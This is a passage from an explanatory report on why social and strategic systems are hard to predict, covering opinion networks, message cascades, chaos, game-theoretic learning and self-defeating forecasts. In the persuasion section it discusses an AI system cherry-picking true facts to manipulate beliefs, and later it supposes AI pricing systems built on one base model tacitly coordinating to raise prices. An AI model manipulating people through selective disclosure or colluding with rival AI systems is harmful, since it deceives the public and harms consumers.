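In the proof, groups of shoppers act as the parts of a computer. Two shoppers who disagree represent one bit, which is true if the first supports the boycott and false if the second does. To reverse a bit, each member of a new pair copies the opposite member of the old pair. To check whether two bits are both true, the first member of a new pair adopts the majority opinion of three people: the first members of both old pairs and someone who always opposes the boycott. That majority supports the boycott only if both bits are true. The second member follows the majority of the two old second members and someone who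 always supports the boycott, and so ends up with the opposite opinion.

Enough of these connections can carry out one step of any program that runs in a limited memory. Feeding the result back to the start makes the network run the program step by step. The network also contains an alarm, which can be four people like Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev who switch sides every day while the program runs. If the program halts, the two members of some pair come to agree, which upsets the alarm's balance. The four then become unanimous, and the rest of the network soon follows. The network therefore settles only if the program halts, and deciding whether a program with limited memory ever halts is PSPACE-complete.

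This theorem is about what happens eventually. A network of 100 people has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of opinions and could pass through a great many of them before it settles or repeats. Forecasting a fixed number of days ahead is much easier, because the forecaster can simulate each day. If a million shoppers each listen to 100 others, simulating a year of daily updates takes about 36.5 billion elementary steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in under a minute.

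The structure of the network also matters. If influence never runs in a circle, as when columnists influence readers who influence nobody, the process settles within as many steps as the longest chain of influence. If all influence is mutual, the process reaches its final pattern in a polynomial number of steps, though that pattern may be endless switching. Forecasting each group separately can fail. Chistikov and colleagues give a small example of two groups that always settle on their own but may never settle when one influences the other. They leave open how hard the problem is for random networks, where a result would be better evidence about typical cases.

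### Governments that respond to polls

In *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata* (1991), Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied a different model and found an exact boundary between rules that make prediction easy and rules that make it hard. A population consists of identical individuals, each in one of several states, or moods. At every step, a central authority counts how many people are in each mood and, following a fixed rule, sends everyone the same signal, 0 or 1. A person's next mood depends only on their present mood and the signal. The task is to predict everyone's mood after T steps, where T may be a number with many digits.

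Buss and colleagues proved that prediction is quick whenever the authority's rule treats all moods alike, as "send 1 if at least 1,000 people share any one mood" does. Prediction is PSPACE-complete for every rule that singles out particular moods, such as "send 1 if at least 1,000 people are angry".

The proof for the easy rules starts from the fact that people in the same mood get the same signal and so stay together, which means groups can merge but never split. Group sizes stay the same between mergers, so a rule that depends only on sizes gives the same signal each time, and each group soon repeats a cycle of moods. With K moods there are fewer than K mergers, so the predictor simulates at most about K² steps and finds the rest by arithmetic. If the rule instead depends on how many people are angry, the signal can change whenever a group enters or leaves that mood, and these changes can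 encode a computation.

Buss and colleagues illustrate this with a government that bases its decisions on opinion polls. They write that unless we know more about how moods change, the only policies with predictable results seem to be those that ignore which mood people are in. This looks discouraging because real governments do care whether voters are angry or content.

However, this prediction problem is hard only when there are many moods. People who start in the same mood always move together, so with four moods there are at most 4⁴ = 256 arrangements, and the pattern must begin to repeat within 256 steps. With 20 moods, the limit is about 10²⁶ steps. Pollsters usually sort people into a handful of categories, but the model requires people in the same category to behave identically, and they may not.

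### How far a message spreads

Neither of these models involves chance, but the independent cascade model does. Researchers use it for rumours, advertising and epidemics. A person who receives a message tries once to pass it to each contact, and each attempt succeeds with a known probability. The forecaster wants to know how many people the message will reach on average.

Suppose Ann sends a message to Ben and Cara, who both pass on what they get to Dev, and each of the four links works independently with probability 1/2. Ben and Cara each get the message half the time. Each route to Dev works with probability 1/4, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. Counting Ann, the message reaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 7/16 ≈ 2.44 people on average.

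In a large network the routes overlap, so the forecaster can't just multiply their chances of failing. Dev's probability of 7/16 also means that 7 of the 16 possible sets of working links connect him to Ann, so calculating such a probability exactly amounts to counting the sets of links that connect two people. This counting problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any problem in NP. *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2010) uses this argument to prove that computing the expected reach of a message exactly is #P-hard.

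An approximate answer is much easier to get. A computer can decide at random which links work, see what share of the network the message reaches, and repeat. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of M independent runs is likely to be from the true expected share. Since each run gives a share between 0 and 1,

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Mε²).

To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, we set ε = 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05:

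M ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

The size of the network does not appear in this formula, but it does affect the computation needed for each run, which grows at most in proportion to the number of people and links. *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (Požar and Krész, 2026) reports that studies commonly use about 10,000 runs. Estimating every individual's chance of being reached is only slightly harder. For a million people, about 87,500 runs are enough to estimate all the probabilities simultaneously to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

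Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs. In a network of a million people, an error of one percentage point is 10,000 people, which is too large to be useful for a message that will reach only 50. *Outward Influence and Cascade Size Estimation in Billion-scale Networks* (2017) explains that keeping the error small relative to the expected reach takes more runs as that reach shrinks. Ranking people by influence can require a relative error of around one in 100,000, according to *Linear-Time Exact Computation of Influence Spread on Bounded-Pathwidth Graphs* (2026), and sampling would then need on the order of 10¹⁰ runs. That paper instead gives a fast exact method for long, thin networks, which a program can process from one end to the other while keeping track of only a few people at a time.

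Even a perfect estimate of the average can be a poor forecast of one campaign. If a message reaches almost no one nine times in ten and otherwise reaches half the network, its expected share is about 5%, an outcome that never happens. *Sketch-based Influence Maximization and Computation* (2014) notes that typical behaviour is often more relevant than the expected value when outcomes vary widely. The same 18,445 runs can estimate the probability of a large cascade to within one percentage point.

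Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the error from simulating too few runs, and the probabilities on the links may also be wrong. If each person who hears a message passes it to 0.9 new people on average, the message reaches about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 people in a large network for each person who starts it. If the true average is 0.95, the message reaches about 20.

A company that wants to use these forecasts must also decide whom to tell first. Finding the best group of a given size is NP-hard. However, repeatedly adding the person who most increases the expected reach gets at least 63% of the best possible reach if the estimates are exact. Chen and colleagues reported that this method took hours to choose 50 people in a network of 15,000. Their faster method, which ignores unlikely routes of spread, handled networks with more than a million links and reached about as many people on the networks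 where they could run both.

### People who learn from what others do

Sampling fails when people reason carefully about each other's behaviour. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies perfectly rational people who want to know whether something is true, such as whether a share price will rise. Each person has one private piece of evidence. In every round, they all announce which answer they think more likely, see their neighbours' announcements, and update their opinions by the rules of probability. Everyone knows the network and how reliable each person's evidence is.

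The first two rounds are simple. People announce what their own evidence suggests, then add up the evidence that their neighbours' announcements revealed. In the third round, Ann has to work out why Ben changed his mind. People she can't see may have influenced him, and some of them may also have influenced Cara, so she can't count Ben and Cara as independent sources. She has to consider every combination of private evidence that fits what she has seen, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of people she can't see.

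Hązła and colleagues prove that working out the third announcement is already NP-hard. With more rounds, it becomes PSPACE-hard to tell whether a person is almost certain the answer is yes or almost certain it is no, so even a very rough approximation is hard in the worst case.

Sampling works for cascades because each run takes little computation and the forecaster can use every run. A rare combination of working links can't change the expected share by more than its own probability. But to estimate Ann's opinion by simulation, a forecaster would have to discard every run that doesn't match what Ann has seen. If she has seen 40 independent announcements, each equally likely to go either way, only about one run in a trillion matches. To keep 18,445 matching runs, the forecaster would need about 20 quadrillion runs.

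Once the other runs are gone, one rare combination can also decide the answer. The proof builds a hard logical puzzle into the network so that Ann is almost certain of one answer if the puzzle has any solution and of the other if it has none. A forecaster who samples at random will probably miss a lone solution. To predict the whole crowd instead of one person's opinion, the forecaster must work out what these rational people would announce in each run, which is the same hard problem.

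The crowd's final opinion may still be easy to predict. Hązła and colleagues mention an earlier theorem that in large networks where influence is mutual and private evidence varies continuously, these rational people almost always end up agreeing on the truth. Someone who already knew the truth could predict that consensus without working out how anyone reached it. Hązła and colleagues also leave open whether the problem stays hard for evidence people have a reasonable chance of receiving.

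Real people probably don't resemble these agents. As with equilibria that are too hard to compute, people in a hard network must be doing something simpler. Hązła and colleagues note that economists often justify simpler models on the grounds that full Bayesian reasoning is unrealistically complicated, and their theorem formally supports that view. In one such model, by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person adopts a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions, and a forecaster needs only one multiplication per connection per round. In the voter model, people copy a randomly chosen neighbour, so sampling works again. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence that real crowds are hard to predict. It doesn't show which simpler rule people follow, so a forecaster would have to learn that from data.

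### Finding a persuasive set of facts

An AI system might try to get the reaction it wants by choosing what to tell people. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) considers a persuader who has a list of true facts and discloses only some of them to try to raise a listener's belief in a claim above a threshold. Wojtowicz argues that this problem is NP-complete, so a persuasive selection is easy to check but can be hard to find.

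The problem is hard because each fact can change what the others imply. Suppose the grocery chain wants shoppers to believe that it offers good value. Telling them only that it raised prices by 5% hurts its case, and telling them only that its suppliers raised prices by 9% might too, because shoppers would expect further increases. Together, though, the two facts suggest that the chain absorbed part of its suppliers' increase, so the chain can't judge each fact on its own.

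Wojtowicz's proof contains a mistake. It uses cases in which the listener must become completely certain, but these cases are easy, because further true facts can't undo a certainty and the persuader can therefore disclose everything. A different construction does prove the theorem. In it, each fact a prosecutor can disclose rules out several innocent explanations but also one version of the accusation, and one innocent explanation survives whatever the prosecutor discloses. To make the accusation likely enough, the prosecutor must rule out all the other innocent explanations with only a few facts. Choosing those facts amounts to solving the set cover problem, which is to find a small collection of sets that covers everything, and that problem is NP-hard.

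The theorem concerns the worst case and assumes that the persuader knows exactly how the listener will respond to any selection of facts. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is easy when each fact is a separate measurement of the same quantity, because the persuader can report only the favourable ones. The paper also cites several studies in which language models persuaded people effectively. A persuader who only needs to shift opinion somewhat doesn't have to solve the hard cases.

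### Chaos

A faster computer does not remove the limit that chaos sets on prediction, because small errors in what is known about the present grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts, which become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

Repeatedly multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by 5 and keeping only the part after the decimal point is a chaotic process. Starting from 0.3141, five steps give 0.5705, 0.8525, 0.2625, 0.3125 and 0.5625. Starting from 0.3142, they give 0.5710, 0.8550, 0.2750, 0.3750 and 0.8750. The gap grows fivefold at each step, from 0.0001 to 0.3125. The calculation is trivial, but a forecaster who knows the starting number to only three decimal places can't predict where it will be after five steps.

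If the initial error is e₀, the error after t steps is e₀ × 5ᵗ until it is as large as the system allows. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely therefore makes forecasts useful for only

ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 6.908 / 1.609 ≈ 4.3

more steps. Another thousandfold improvement buys another 4.3. If errors only doubled at each step, the same improvement would buy about ten steps, so the value of better data depends heavily on how fast errors grow.

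Chaos and computational hardness can occur separately. The multiplication rule is chaotic but easy to calculate. The polled populations of Buss and colleagues can be PSPACE-hard to predict, but they have finitely many states and so cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. Buss and colleagues call their paper only an "allegory" about chaos. *butterflies and complexity theories* (2011), a computer science blog post, discusses a simple chaotic formula that conventional wisdom holds to be computationally hard to predict, and notes that nobody seems to have proved it.

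Averages and frequencies often stay predictable after individual results become unpredictable. For almost every starting number, the multiplication rule gives a result below 0.2 a fifth of the time in the long run. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next July may still know how many rainy days July usually has. Heninger and Johnson describe two exceptions. In some chaotic systems the frequencies drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on where the system started.

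Grouping can also help with systems that are hard to compute. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied rows of cells that change according to their neighbours. For some of these systems, simulating each step seems to be the only way to find the exact state of every cell. But when Israeli and Goldenfeld combined cells into blocks and ignored some of the detail, they found simpler rules that correctly predicted the blocks. A retailer that needs to predict only monthly sales could benefit similarly, if those sales follow a rule that doesn't depend on the ignored details.

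An AI system that acts repeatedly can also work around chaos by measuring again. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their actions daily as errors grew. If the grocery chain's errors grew fivefold each week, the error in a forecast for next week would be only five times the error in this week's data. The chain could use new data to change its prices every week, without forecasting a year ahead. This doesn't help with actions that are hard to reverse, such as a merger.

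There is little evidence that whole societies are chaotic in the strict sense. To show that a system is chaotic, researchers need either its equations or many observations that start from nearly identical states, to see whether small differences grow exponentially. A society has no agreed equations and never returns to exactly the same state. Random outside shocks, such as a harvest failure, can also make its history look erratic without any chaos. Researchers have found chaos in mathematical models of players learning a game, but those results don't establish that real societies are chaotic.

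AI Impacts, a research group, judges that markets probably involve some chaos because many traders interact in complicated ways, but it offers no test of this. It thinks the unpredictability of markets is probably better explained by traders looking for patterns and acting on them, which makes the patterns disappear. Its evidence for chaos in individuals is stronger, since single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions. It concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. But people's behaviour is often predictable over much longer periods, so this chaos can't affect everything they do.

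## Actors who try to predict each other

Unlike the crowds in the previous section, which follow the same rules whether or not anyone is forecasting them, a rival firm can forecast what the grocery chain's system will do. When the system acts on a guess about the rival, the rival sees the action and may change its own plans. The game theorist Peyton Young wrote in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (2007) that "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". Dean Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games this feedback stops perfectly rational players from ever learning to predict each other.

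### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins if the pennies match, and Ben wins if they differ. If the loser pays the winner a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Neither can predict which side the other will show, but each can correctly forecast the other's probabilities, which is all Foster and Young require.

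The next version of the game replaces the dollar with treats. Ben buys Ann an ice cream if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the pennies differ, Ann buys Ben a coke if she showed heads or a bag of chips if she showed tails. Ann and Ben play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose Ben has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and Ann expects tails tomorrow, so her best choice is tails. If Ben is also a good predictor, he foresees this and chooses heads, and Ann's prediction is wrong. Any confident prediction leads to a definite act, which a good opponent foresees and exploits. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is about to randomise.

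An exactly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose the first ten days lead Ben to think that Ann will show heads with probability 0.127. Writing u for the value he puts on each outcome, he is indifferent between heads (on the left) and tails (on the right) only if

0.127·u(buy ice cream) + 0.873·u(get chips) = 0.127·u(get coke) + 0.873·u(buy milkshake).

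If Ben's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Different histories could lead him to different predictions, but there are only finitely many ten-day histories, so the probability that his tastes fit any of them is still zero. The same holds on every other day, and for Ann. So every day at least one of them makes a bad prediction.

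### What the theorem assumes and proves

This argument works for players who care only about today's treat, and the economist James Jordan used a similar one in 1993. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead. Their theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses every option, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range of width λ, is added to each payoff. Ann and Ben both know the range and the probabilities, but each learns only their own payoffs. They play the game forever and see every past move. Each always chooses whatever maximises expected payoff, however small the advantage. They can start with any beliefs and use any method of learning that relies only on past moves.

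Let pₜ be Ann's forecast of the probability that Ben shows heads on day t, and qₜ the probability with which he actually intends to. Ann learns to predict if her mean squared error goes to zero:

(1/T) · Σₜ (pₜ − qₜ)² → 0 as the number of days T grows.

A player who learns to predict may still make occasional bad forecasts, provided they become rare enough. Foster and Young prove that if λ is small, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

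The proof has to rule out the possibility that patient players settle into a predictable pattern without randomising. If both players learned to predict, there would eventually be a long stretch of days on which both forecasts were nearly right. Each player can secure an average of about zero by flipping a fair coin, and neither can expect much more, because one player's gains are nearly equal to the other's losses. If Ann were almost certain to show heads on one of these days, Ben would predict this, win that day, and flip coins afterwards, which would earn him clearly more than zero. So both must randomise throughout the stretch. Ann must then be indifferent between showing heads on all of these days and showing tails on all of them, which again has probability zero.

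The theorem concerns whether forecasts match intentions, which is a stricter test than calibration. Suppose Ben shows heads on half of all days but always decides beforehand which side to show. If Ann gives heads a 50% chance every day, her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but her squared error is 0.25 every day.

Foster and Young also show that if normally distributed errors disturb the payoffs of any finite game, there is some chance, possibly tiny, that a player never learns to predict, because the errors may turn the game into something like matching pennies. In the pricing game earlier in this report, each firm earns more in the current week by keeping its old price, whatever the other does. Two firms that knew this and cared only about that week could predict each other from the start.

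### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In a 1993 paper, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered a repeated game in which each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy for the whole game. They showed that if those beliefs give the true strategy any positive probability, which they call a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

Even a very small grain is enough, because Bayesian updating shifts belief towards strategies that predicted past moves well. If Ann initially gave Ben's true strategy a probability of w, then by a standard bound the expected total of her squared errors over the whole infinite game is at most ln(1/w)/2. For w = one in a million, that is 13.8/2 = 6.9. Since the total is finite, her average error per day goes to zero.

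*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with the same structure as the pricing game. Suppose both firms have raised their prices. Each believes the other will keep its price high until some unknown month and then cut it for good, or cut sooner if undercut. Each firm then does best to keep its price high until a cut by its rival seems likely enough, and then to cut. Its rival already considers that strategy possible, so both firms' beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the firms also consider strategies such as copying the rival's last move, the best reply is no longer one of the strategies they consider.

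John Nachbar objected that the condition is hard to meet in general. Foster and Young illustrate his point with two players who each believe the other is flipping a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. Almost every day, each player's updated beliefs make one option strictly better, so each chooses it with certainty, heads on some days and tails on others. Neither is flipping a coin, so each player's beliefs rule out what the other is actually doing. Nachbar argued that in such games it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the players' own best replies.

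Leike and colleagues constructed such a set, which contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, along with the best replies to beliefs about those strategies. Programs that predict each other can produce paradoxes. For example, a program could check which output it is more likely to give, 1 or 0, and then give the other. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program, including one that uses the oracle, will output 1 with more than a given probability. When the probability exactly equals that threshold, the oracle may answer at random. The program in the example then gets each answer half the time, so it outputs 1 half the time without contradiction.

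No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce approximations that eventually reach any desired accuracy, but it can't determine when they have reached it. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its claim for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supply a proof. They also concede that the assumption that all players share the same oracle is hard to justify, though they speculate that a common culture might play a similar role.

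This solution doesn't contradict Foster and Young because it drops their assumption that payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range. Its payoffs have to be computable, which rules out such draws. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value, a coincidence that has probability zero in Foster and Young's setting.

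Players who don't know what game they are in may fail even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, while Ben always shows heads. Each believes that changing this routine would probably mean never winning again, so neither tries it. Ann wins two-thirds of the rounds, although either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts on it for a while, then picks again. This makes players try things they would otherwise avoid, and their play approaches an approximate equilibrium.

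*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to study idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If the grocery chain and its rival ran copies of the same pricing system, each copy could expect the other to do as it does. It would then raise its price, because each firm earns 12 million when both raise prices and 10 million when neither does. A forecaster relying on Nash equilibrium would have predicted that both keep the old price. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that such similarities arise naturally among AI systems built from the same base model.

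### Approximate rationality, averages and regret

Foster and Young's proof depends on players acting on any advantage, however small. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, except that Ben values winning with tails at 1.02. If Ann flips a fair coin, tails earns Ben 0.01 more per round than heads. If Ben were exactly rational, he would always choose tails, and Ann would learn to exploit that. But if he ignores differences that small, he can flip a fair coin too. Both players would then correctly forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round.

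Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may see regular behaviour even when the players can't predict each other. Under a simple rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will choose each move as often as in the past and picks the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the players' moves approach the equilibrium even though their daily forecasts stay poor. The grocery system is close to an outside observer of its shoppers, since few of them try to outguess it, but it is a player when it deals with its rival.

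Players can also do reasonably well without predicting anyone. A player's regret is what the best single option would have earned if played in every round, minus what the player earned. If Ben shows heads in 60 of 100 one-dollar rounds, Ann would have made $20 by always showing heads. If she made $12, her regret is $8, or 8 cents per round.

Some simple rules keep regret low against any opponent. Under one of them, multiplicative weights, a player chooses an option more often the more it would have earned so far. If the player sees what every option would have earned, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average regret after T rounds with N options is at most about √(ln N / (2T)). With ten options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.011.

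If all players keep their regret low, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by ignoring the mediator and always choosing the same option. This is a looser version of the correlated equilibrium described earlier, but the two are the same when each player has only two options, as in the inspection game. That game has only one correlated equilibrium, so if the firm and the regulator both minimise regret, the firm will violate the rule about 20% of the time in the long run. An observer can forecast this without knowing what either side believes. Games with more options often have many coarse correlated equilibria, which makes the forecast less definite.

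### How learning players behave from day to day

Average behaviour can be regular while the players' strategies never settle down. Much of the research on this uses replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology that is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. If xᵢ is how often a player uses option i, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of option i − average payoff).

If an option is used 20% of the time and earns 3 when the average is 2, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 per unit of time.

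Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer studied a form of reinforcement learning in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, they found that the players' strategies followed simple or complicated paths depending on where they started, and that the zero-sum version was chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* explains that the strategies nevertheless keep returning almost exactly to where they began, and that the players' average payoffs are as good as in equilibrium.

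The same paper describes a less orderly kind of chaos among agents whose interests largely coincide but who keep adjusting their behaviour in fixed steps. Their strategies don't return to the starting point. Even their average payoffs are worse than in equilibrium because they persistently fail to coordinate. These agents can have large regret, so the guarantee about averages doesn't apply to them.

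To see whether chaos is common rather than confined to particular examples, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew the payoffs of large two-player games at random from a normal distribution. Their players favour options that have worked well, and one parameter sets how quickly they forget past results. Depending on the settings, the strategies may converge or keep moving in complicated ways. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this to more players. They found that in games with many options, the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Real markets have structure that random payoffs lack, so this result doesn't establish how often real competitors behave chaotically.

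In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved that replicator dynamics in a suitably chosen game can imitate essentially any smooth system, as closely and for as long as desired. They built a game with 11 options in which the players' strategies trace the butterfly-shaped path of the Lorenz equations, a famous example of chaos. The players' regret still falls quickly to zero. Andrade and colleagues conclude that knowing players have no regret gives effectively no insight into their day-to-day behavior.

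*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) shows that replicator dynamics can also carry out any computation. No program can decide for every computation whether it will ever finish, so no general method can tell for every game whether players who learn this way will ever reach a given pattern. The proof assumes continuous time. For players who update in separate steps, the paper shows only that multiplicative weights can simulate computers with limited resources, and it leaves the general case open.

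*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) presents an impossibility theorem that covers every learning rule meeting two conditions. The rule must determine the players' next strategies from their current ones, without chance or memory, and small changes in the current strategies must have small effects on the next. The game mentioned earlier is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all possible strategies has no hole in it. Milionis and colleagues prove that, because of this mismatch in shape, every such rule fails to reach an equilibrium from some starting points.

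Suitable rules exist for almost all other games. But Milionis and colleagues also found a family of similar games in which no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, where players could still gain up to about 9% of the payoff range by switching. These games don't require payoffs to coincide exactly. The standard for convergence is demanding, because a rule also fails if players who start near one equilibrium can drift away from it. The theorem does not cover rules that involve chance, and the paper cites one by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium.

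*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) calls Nash equilibrium a fundamentally incomplete description of long-term behaviour. Someone who knows the players' learning rule and current strategies can still calculate their next few moves.

### When one side predicts better

Foster and Young prove that at least one player fails to predict, so the other may still succeed. They also assume that players learn only from past moves in the game. An AI system that had learned a rival's costs from other data would violate that assumption, as would a rival that followed habits instead of optimising.

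People have habits in games like these. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people played against a computer that chose at random. They were more likely to change their move after a loss or a draw than after a win. After losing with rock, for example, they tended to switch to scissors. An opponent who knew this could play rock next and win more often than chance.

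Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, paired players at random and found persistent cycles across whole groups. A simple model of individual responses reproduced the cycles with no parameters fitted to the data.

Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, used a game that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the rest of the group. Groups fell into regular cycles, with people thinking roughly two steps ahead. Their depth of reasoning increased by about half a step with each session, so an opponent who relied on an estimate of that depth would have to keep updating it.

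At one dollar a round, someone who predicts an opponent's penny with accuracy a earns 2a − 1 dollars per round on average. An accuracy of 55% is worth 10 cents a round, or $100 over 1,000 rounds. The weaker player can reduce this average gain to zero by flipping a fair coin, because neither intelligence nor data helps to predict the result. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that humans are poor at behaving randomly, but a coin or a random-number generator solves that problem.

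Randomising can also protect a regulator from a firm that predicts well. In the inspection game, suppose the regulator inspects every fourth day and the firm works out the schedule. The firm violates the rule on the other three days, gains 2 each time, and is never fined, so it earns 1.5 per day on average. If the regulator instead decides each morning at random, with the equilibrium probability of 1/4, it inspects just as often on average, but the firm can't predict which days are safe and earns nothing on average from violating.

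This defence is useful only where interests conflict. A shopper who wants the cheapest milk would lose money by choosing a shop at random, and a supplier who wants repeat orders has reason to be predictable. A rival that randomised its prices to confuse the chain's system would sometimes charge a price it knew was less profitable, so it would randomise only if being unpredictable was worth more than the lost profit.

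## Forecasts that change their own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to a forecast they believe and their reactions make it wrong. For example, if a trusted forecaster announces that wheat will be expensive next autumn, farmers plant more and the price stays low. Morgenstern also used a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes can take the train to Dover or get off at an earlier station, and whichever he plans to do, Professor Moriarty can work out the plan and be waiting for him.

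Moriarty wants Holmes's plan to fail, like a player in matching pennies. The farmers only want a good price for their wheat and don't care whether the forecaster is right, so a forecaster who knows how they respond to announcements may be able to allow for that response.

### Allowing for the response

Two articles from 1954 made this reply precise. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) modelled a commodity market. Herbert Simon discussed elections, where a poll can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

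Suppose the grocery chain publishes a probability p that its car parks will fill up on the Saturday before a holiday. Some shoppers who see a high number come on another day, so the true probability is 0.8 − 0.6p. If the chain announces 0.8, so many shoppers stay away that the true probability is only 0.32. To be correct, the chain needs an announcement that equals the probability it produces:

p = 0.8 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

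Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. One always exists if small changes in the announcement have only small effects on the true probability. That probability can't be lower than an announcement of 0 or higher than an announcement of 1, so as the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point. Both 1954 articles used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

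Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are already present in private prediction, and that a forecaster who understands a market well enough to predict it privately can also predict it publicly. But *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the public forecaster must also know how far people will believe the announcement. If shoppers react only half as strongly, the true probability is 0.8 − 0.3p and the correct announcement is about 0.62. If the chain still announced 0.5, its car parks would be full 65% of the time.

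Palacio-Vera finds that the forecaster needs less knowledge if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be jammed. Because these people revise their expectations after each mistake, the group reaches the same equilibrium whether or not they believed the forecast. If nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true because people fully believe it, even when no correct private forecast was possible.

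The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. Each shopper's choice is discrete, but the probability of a full car park can still vary smoothly. If the chain instead forecasts the number of shoppers, every number it could announce may turn out to be wrong. However, if raising the announced number by one changes at most one shopper's decision, some announcement will be off by at most one.

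A more serious difficulty is that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data (Jordan 1980, *On the predictability of economic events*). Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in principle in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

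### Responses that jump

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose a health agency vaccinates a town whenever a published forecast puts the chance of an outbreak at 50% or more, and an outbreak happens exactly when the agency doesn't vaccinate. Any forecast below 50% is too low, because the outbreak is then certain, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, because vaccination prevents the outbreak.

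The forecaster can do better on average by randomising. If it flips a coin for each of many towns to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.5, about half the towns will have outbreaks, and the average forecast will be 0.495. Choosing between 0.499 and 0.5 would bring the average forecast even closer to the share of towns with outbreaks.

These forecasts look good only to someone who treats 0.49 and 0.5 as practically the same number. Every town with a forecast of 0.49 has an outbreak, and no town with a forecast of 0.5 does. Once the forecast is announced, anyone who knows the agency's threshold, including the forecaster, can tell whether the town will have an outbreak. But if the forecaster announced that prediction instead, the announcement would make it false.

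### Stable and optimal forecasts

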